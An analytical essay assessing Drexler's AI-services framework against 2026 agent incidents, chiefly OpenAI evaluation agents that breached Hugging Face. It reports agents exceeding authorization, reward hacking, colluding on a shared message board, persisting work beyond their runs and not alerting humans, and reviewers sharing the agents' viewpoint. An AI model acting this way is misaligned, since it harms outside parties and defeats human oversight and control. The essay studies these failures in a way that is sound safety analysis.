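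Some of the agents knew the breach was unauthorized. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part. A third, which was probably helping with the break-in, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Ethical doubts like these rarely stopped the agents. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none that tried.

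### Breaches in other companies' tests

Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The tests did not authorize access to real organizations, whatever the models inferred about their surroundings. But the misconfiguration makes these cases harder to interpret than OpenAI's. A model told to attack a simulated company, but accidentally connected to a real one, may be following its instructions as it understands them. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had often recorded in their reasoning that it was off limits.

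The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own, so at most about 16% of the runs were affected. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. A quirk of one company's training therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

### A bounded task with unbounded means

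The breach doesn't refute Drexler's argument in section 19 about longer-term goals. The agents sought access in order to pass a test, and there is no sign that they planned to use it for other goals afterwards. But the breach confirms, on a much larger scale, what the laboratory's office tasks had suggested, that an agent may take far-reaching steps to complete a small task.

In section 23.6, Drexler describes ordinary objectives as limited in "purpose, scope of action, allocated resources, and permissible side-effects". ExploitGym limited the purpose by giving each agent one flag to retrieve, and it limited the scope of action through instructions and a sandbox that turned out to have security holes. The agents had enough resources for many of them to run for days, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Side effects did not count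 toward the score.

Training had already taught the research model to ignore such limits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and again earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

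That trend fits poorly with Drexler's prediction in section 11.6 that stronger optimization brings stronger constraints. It doesn't refute the prediction, because OpenAI was rewarding the side effects that Drexler wanted developers to penalize. OpenAI says it constantly looks for reward hacks and has patched the vast majority of those it has observed. If a company with its resources can't reliably penalize side effects, others will probably struggle too.

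Impossible tasks make the condition harder to meet. Suppose that a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so a cheat with even a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward, at 0.01 points. If the developer catches cheating 10% of the time, deterring that cheat takes a penalty of more than 0.1 points (0.01 / 0.1), and deterring one that works half the time takes more than 5 points (0.5 / 0.1).

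The developer could instead give 0.6 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, which beats the 50% cheat without any penalty. But then someone has to know which tasks are impossible, or agents may learn to give up on the hard ones. OpenAI knew only that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

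The help agents gave each other is more of a problem for Drexler than their cheating. By his reasoning, an agent optimized for a bounded task shouldn't spend effort on what happens after the task ends. Yet some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after their own runs had finished. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then directed work by hundreds of agents. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service.

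Each run ended, but the project outlasted most of them because the notes survived. According to OpenAI, the model had learned in training that working with other agents was useful, and then applied that lesson where it had no permission to. Drexler warned in section 14.8 that connected AI services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". This warning describes the incident better than anything in section 19.

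### Why the agents cooperated

The agents on the message board met most of the conditions that, according to section 20 of Drexler's report, make collusion easier. Nearly all were copies of one model, and some had identical tasks. They exchanged messages for days on a board that every participant could read and that served as a shared memory.

Drexler expected large groups to find collusion harder, but 1,200 agents cooperated closely enough to divide up the work, agree on rules for stopping one another's actions and, by the end, sign some messages to prevent impersonation. There were quarrels and accidents, and much of the work led nowhere, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that benefited from the board while leaving the shared work to others.

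The size of the group probably mattered little because the agents had almost nothing to compete for. One agent's passing didn't stop another from passing, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Collusion among rival shops is fragile because each can profit by undercutting the rest. These agents had no such incentive, so their cooperation is weak evidence about systems that developers have deliberately set against one another.

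Similarity also makes a large group of agents less likely to report a problem. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would be about 6 in a million (0.99^1200). Copies of one model aren't independent, and if one doesn't report a problem, the others probably won't either. Most of the agents also had no obvious way to reach a person. A reporting channel and a few monitors built on a different model might have changed the outcome more than any number of extra copies.

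Drexler calls collusion "fragile and easily disrupted" in a section heading, but after OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, agents built another within two days of returning to work. He makes the stronger claim in section 23.10 that AI systems assigned to monitor others "need not be thwarted by collusion". The incident didn't test this directly, since nobody had assigned these agents to monitor one another. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system, in which one model checks another's actions, on a set of the transcripts. In preliminary results, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

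The independent investigation gives a reason for caution about such reviewers. There were more than a thousand enormous transcripts, too many for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to protect its peers, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. This case suggests Drexler was right to want critics that differ from the systems they criticize.

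### Products and systems under test

Lemkin was a customer using a finished product, while the breaches disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic happened during evaluations. OpenAI's involved a prototype, missing safeguards, huge budgets and a large share of impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that adding the harness and standing instructions from its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company with most to gain from it, but it is plausible because a reminder of the rules also made shortcuts much rarer in laboratory tests.

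Even with that result, the breach is relevant to products. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and its agents took part after OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards. Hugging Face's servers were also real, like those a customer's agent might damage. A company that tests dangerous abilities without production safeguards needs a stronger sandbox to compensate, because a sandbox failure also harms outsiders.

### Missing denominators and unreported failures

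These incidents are hard to convert into rates. Nobody has published how many Replit sessions like Lemkin's ended without a deletion. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched in July. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board, and if there were 80,000, 1.5% did. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A rare discovery by a few agents can therefore lead nearly all the agents that hear of it to act the same way, and an average over all runs would hide this.

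Incidents with an outside victim are also more likely to become public. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events by then without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI published the events of May and June only after the breach forced an investigation. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have learned of those events. Successful reward hacks are even easier to miss because the only trace they leave is a good score.

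This bias makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A developer that searches its old transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have worse agents than one that doesn't. Wijk and colleagues admit that this problem influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, because they didn't want their report to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

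The inquiry had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had no access to the research model, and the agreed questions excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover this, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, though METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI is still the only source of evidence that training rewarded cheating and unauthorized cooperation.

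## How Drexler and others have reassessed the framework

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his 2019 report section by section, and he has since written essays that treat the rise of agents as a trend he anticipated. Others have defended or attacked the framework, mostly in blog posts and forum threads. These verdicts are weaker evidence than measurements, because an author chooses how strictly to read his old claims and a critic chooses which passages to attack. They are most useful when someone concedes a point that hurts his case or makes a new prediction that could turn out wrong.

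### Drexler's grades for his own report

Overall, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality well. He summarized 28 of the report's 40 sections and commented on how they looked after GPT-4. His comments bear on five of the six claims.

| Claim | Drexler's comment in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Services have made AGI agents less valuable, but people will probably build them | Kept, with a concession |
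| Order | GPT-4 shows signs of general intelligence, yet people can use it for ordinary focused tasks | Kept |
| Separation | Developers pool learning in one model, then adapt it to many uses | Kept |
| Specialization | He had expected specialized systems, but one general technology now provides many services | Revised |
| Bounded tasks | A language model can pursue bounded goals or propose world conquest, depending on its prompt | Kept, with a warning |
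| Authority | None | Not assessed |

He left out sections 26 to 37, which he considered outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarize. They include section 27, on why people would keep making strategic decisions themselves, and section 29, where he predicts that broad services will precede superintelligent agents. His favourable overall verdict therefore doesn't cover the claim about authority, and it covers the claim about order only through an earlier section.

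Drexler's remark that the development of AGI agents "seems likely" largely repeats what he wrote in 2019. His more important concession is about how hard such agents are to build. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complex than a set of services. In 2023 he granted that language models combine broad abilities in one system, which undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" and made general agents "more directly accessible".

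As agents get easier to build, Drexler's forecast depends more on their extra value over services being close to zero. If an AGI agent would earn its owner $10 million more than services could, many people would build it for an extra $5 million, but nobody sensible would for an extra $50 million. Elsewhere in the review, Drexler still calls powerful unitary agents "strictly riskier and more difficult" to develop than equally capable systems of task-focused agents. This can be true even as agents get easier to build, if language models made both designs easier. But he doesn't estimate how far the gap in difficulty has narrowed.

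Drexler also expected the most versatile services to behave towards their users like aligned, general agents, but to have an internal structure that people could monitor and correct more easily. If he is right, a customer can't tell from a product's behaviour whether it fits his model. She would have to know whether separate components propose, check and carry out its actions.

### Open agencies

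Drexler describes that structure in an essay on "open agencies", his preferred model for large tasks. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, which plans and acts within one opaque process.

One of Drexler's examples of a suitable task is building a factory. In an open agency, several generative models would draft plans from the same prompt, and other models would compare the plans and look for flaws. People would use this advice to choose a plan. Separate agents would then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors reported problems so that people could revise the plan. The goal is only a prompt, so people could change it by writing a new one. Drexler thinks this avoids the problem of an agent that defends its goal against change.

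In *The Platform*, a later essay, Drexler applies the bounded-task claim to very ambitious planning. A model might draft a scheme that spans decades and uses vast resources, but its task ends when it delivers the draft. That seems right about drafting. However, carrying out the scheme still takes decades, and someone has to keep it on course. If people give that job to an agent with a permanent memory, they bring back the long-term goal that the division of labour was supposed to remove.

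The open agency model also moves specialization from the models to their roles. Drexler stresses that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of these roles. This version fits the agent products much better, but it gives up some of the safety that he had expected from systems without unneeded abilities. It also makes independent criticism harder to arrange. Drexler replies that developers can make models more diverse through training, fine-tuning and prompting. Prompting is the easiest of these, but it probably does the least to stop two copies of a model from making the same mistake.

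Drexler accepts unitary agents for narrow tasks such as driving, and a coding agent that plans, edits and tests a bug fix in one loop could fall under this exception. For larger projects, he argues that any gains in simplicity from merging the roles "would be illusory". Kim and colleagues found that dividing a task among agents often made the results worse when each step depended closely on the last, which counts against his argument for tasks of that kind. But their benchmarks scored task success, whereas the main benefit Drexler claims for separate roles is control over decisions with serious consequences.

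### What Drexler says he anticipated

By June 2025, companies were selling agents widely, and Drexler wrote in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that the term "agentic" had become fashionable but often obscured what was happening. He thought the important development was that AI systems could coordinate tools and other models. He said he had anticipated this change in 2019, though he'd had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models.

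In the essay, Drexler gives a new version of the specialization claim, in which a large general model coordinates smaller expert ones. He supports it with an argument about the computation needed for training, which is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters times the amount of training data. Developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 5 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the large one.

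This overstates the gain if the small models all have to learn the same basics. Suppose each needs 45 billion of its 50 billion parameters for general knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic. Together, the hundred models can then hold 45 + 100 × 5 = 545 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, barely more than the single large model. The 45 billion figure is invented, but some overlap is unavoidable, and Ngo had raised the same problem of shared abilities in 2019.

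Drexler blamed the limited results so far on the human effort needed to build specialized models and to coordinate them, and expected AI to remove both obstacles. At the end of 2025, nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index still relied on three families of general models. This is only mild evidence against his prediction, because six months was a short time for such a change. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialization, but it recommends what the field should do and is not evidence that developers are doing it.

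Drexler made his broadest claim to have been right in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that looks back over two years of his articles. It mentions Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Jack Clark discussed it in *Import AI 441* on January 19, 2026, so it appeared between those dates. Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant, that "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behaviour rather than "autonomous goal-pursuit", and that his framework "anticipated this direction". These statements concern the forecast's claims about specialization and bounded tasks.

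Drexler's footnote to the sentence about agents offers little support for it. It cites a post from Berkeley AI Research and two of his own essays. The Berkeley post dates from February 2024, a month before Devin launched, so it can't show how people used the agent products that followed. In one of the essays, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, the main evidence of industry adoption is a paragraph that Claude wrote from another AI system's research report. Drexler says he didn't verify the paragraph and asks readers not to cite its details as facts.

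Part of what he wrote is better supported. Most Claude Code turns are short, and most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fixed the order of their agents' steps, so these agents mostly perform limited tasks. The statement about many components is true if search engines and compilers count, but much less true if the components have to be different AI models.

Drexler also writes in the essay that his work "is not an exercise in prediction". That reasonably describes an analysis of options, but it's hard to reconcile with taking credit for a trend. If the agent products count as a success for the framework, the general models inside them should count as a failure of the 2019 claim about distinct systems.

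Drexler also writes in the essay that practical architectures "naturally" give AI systems adversarial roles, which prevents them from colluding. About six months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated in the Hugging Face breach, with no critics or monitors among them. The breach shows that a leading developer didn't arrive at Drexler's design naturally, even for a test of dangerous abilities, though it doesn't show that the design would fail, because OpenAI hadn't built an open agency.

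### Copies of one model

The most detailed criticism came in a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. According to the post, Drexler had overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In the post's hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion once and then $1 billion per task. Automating ten tasks would cost $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with a foundation model.

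On these numbers, almost nothing would be automated until someone had built the general model, and then many services would follow quickly. Automation wouldn't spread gradually from cheap tasks to expensive ones. This contradicts the specialization claim, since the services would all derive from one model and might share its faults. It is compatible with the order claim but makes it less reassuring, because society might have little time to adjust between the first broad services and much more capable systems.

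The author also expected that very few companies could afford such models. Another participant recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. Concentration among AI companies therefore doesn't count against his framework, although some readers had assumed it would.

The post gave Drexler credit for expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that "acts as a unified entity". One commenter disagreed, arguing that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, and formed no factions. He thought the technology was already closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, that its copies didn't work together towards long-term goals, and that different prompts could give them different values.

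The commenter expected AI to become more agentic, and offered to bet on the trend and reassess it after two years. He thought dangerous systems would probably come from larger language models that ran in agent loops and kept learning during use. AI has since become more agentic, as he predicted. But the agent products of 2026 still ran on fixed weights, so the separation claim has so far held up against his prediction about learning.

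The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence about whether copies act as one, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model. They cooperated closely but didn't act entirely as one. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the investigators also found conflict. Even so, the copies behaved more as the commenter expected than as Drexler expected, although nobody had given them competing roles.

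### Who would want an AGI agent

Drexler wrote in 2023 that he knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value of powerful unitary agents. A commenter on his review argued that an individual who wants more money would find enormous value in an agent that earned it in a completely open-ended way with little supervision. Services might do everything the productive economy needed without giving this person what he wanted. The agent the commenter described resembles the money-maximizer that Drexler had called unpleasantly realistic.

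In the discussion of foundation models, another participant suggested how Drexler might reply. If a million people told the same model to make money, their agents would try the same strategies and compete away the profits, leaving each owner with an ordinary return, like that of an index fund. An agent would earn more only for an owner who already had some advantage, such as a good business, and that owner would probably supervise the agent.

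This is a good reply where trading is honest. It suggests that open-ended agents might become less attractive as more people used them. But the participant who proposed it also saw that agents might make money by fraud if defences improved more slowly than attacks. Agents may also avoid competing with one another, as they did when they fixed prices in the simulated vending market.

The authority claim, which Drexler didn't grade, came up in an argument about war. One person argued that a self-modifying weapon would fail acceptance testing, since the delivered system might differ from the one that passed. Another answered that an army would still need the option as a deterrent, because a rival that automated slightly more could react faster. A further reply was that self-modification was unimportant and that the advantage came from having one system that held the whole operational picture.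 The disagreement is factual, but no agent product can settle it. Drexler's distinction between fast tactical decisions and slower strategic ones addresses part of the worry, though it helps less if one system makes both.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, thinks Drexler has said too little about the demand for agents. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, published in early 2026, he lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the topics Drexler mostly leaves out. This is a serious omission for the value claim, which is about those circumstances.

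Cotton-Barratt also thinks Drexler's recent writing is meant to make readers aware of the AI systems people could build. He argues that it is not a straight prediction of how people will build AI, nor quite a prescription for how they should. On this view, it would be a mistake to score the recent essays as forecasts. The 2019 report, however, does contain predictions, some of which Drexler didn't hedge.

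A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* objected that Drexler had a poor record. The commenter said that in 1995 he gave the worst forecasts of seven futurists, predicting advanced nanotechnology and uploaded minds by 2026. Cotton-Barratt replied that Drexler was better at describing possible technologies than at predicting when they would arrive. That defence works fairly well for the services model, which has no timetable. The old forecasts are still a reason for caution when Drexler writes that people "readily could" build something, since a technology can be possible in principle but impractical for decades.

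### Facts and the word "agent"

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the framework its most favourable reading. He credits Drexler with realizing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. This supports the order claim. Anthropic sells such services, so Clark isn't a neutral judge, but the products described above mostly fit his reading.

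In the same newsletter, he describes setting research agents to work before a hike and collecting their reports afterwards. He expects soon to have agents that work "increasingly of their own free will". A research report is a bounded task, so his agents in January were services in Drexler's sense, but the agents he expects next might not be. His praise for Drexler doesn't extend to the value claim.

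Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different meanings of "agent". A LessWrong critic called Drexler's vision "a beautiful fantasy", arguing that agents are powerful and will exist alongside services. Someone replied that Drexler was worried about a much narrower class, agents whose goals cover large parts of the world, and that it was unclear whether he and the critic disagreed. Drexler had always expected some of the services to be task-focused agents.

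Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, uses a language model to direct 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Its developers and Drexler agree about how it works but label it differently. The developers call it a general-purpose AI agent, while Drexler presents it as an example of orchestrated specialists.

The critic also argued that AI agents could use every tool available to people, so a person in the loop would eventually only get in the way. Drexler thinks people can keep choosing the goals and plans without losing the benefits of advanced AI. This disagreement is factual, so a definition can't settle it. One would have to compare systems that leave these choices to people with systems that don't, once both kinds are good at making them.

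Disagreement about what AI systems want may matter less for safety than it seems. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites Drexler to support his view that AI systems lack the drives of evolved creatures. He argues that their goals are narrow and depend on context, and that a system nobody prompts will stay idle forever. This argument supports the bounded-task claim, and standing assignments don't refute it, because an owner has to set them up.

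But an agent doesn't need a lasting drive to do serious damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Drexler allows for this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he lists reward hacking among the real risks and treats it as a problem of engineering and governance. Even if his account of these systems' drives is right, it is still an open question whether developers can solve that problem before they give agents more access.
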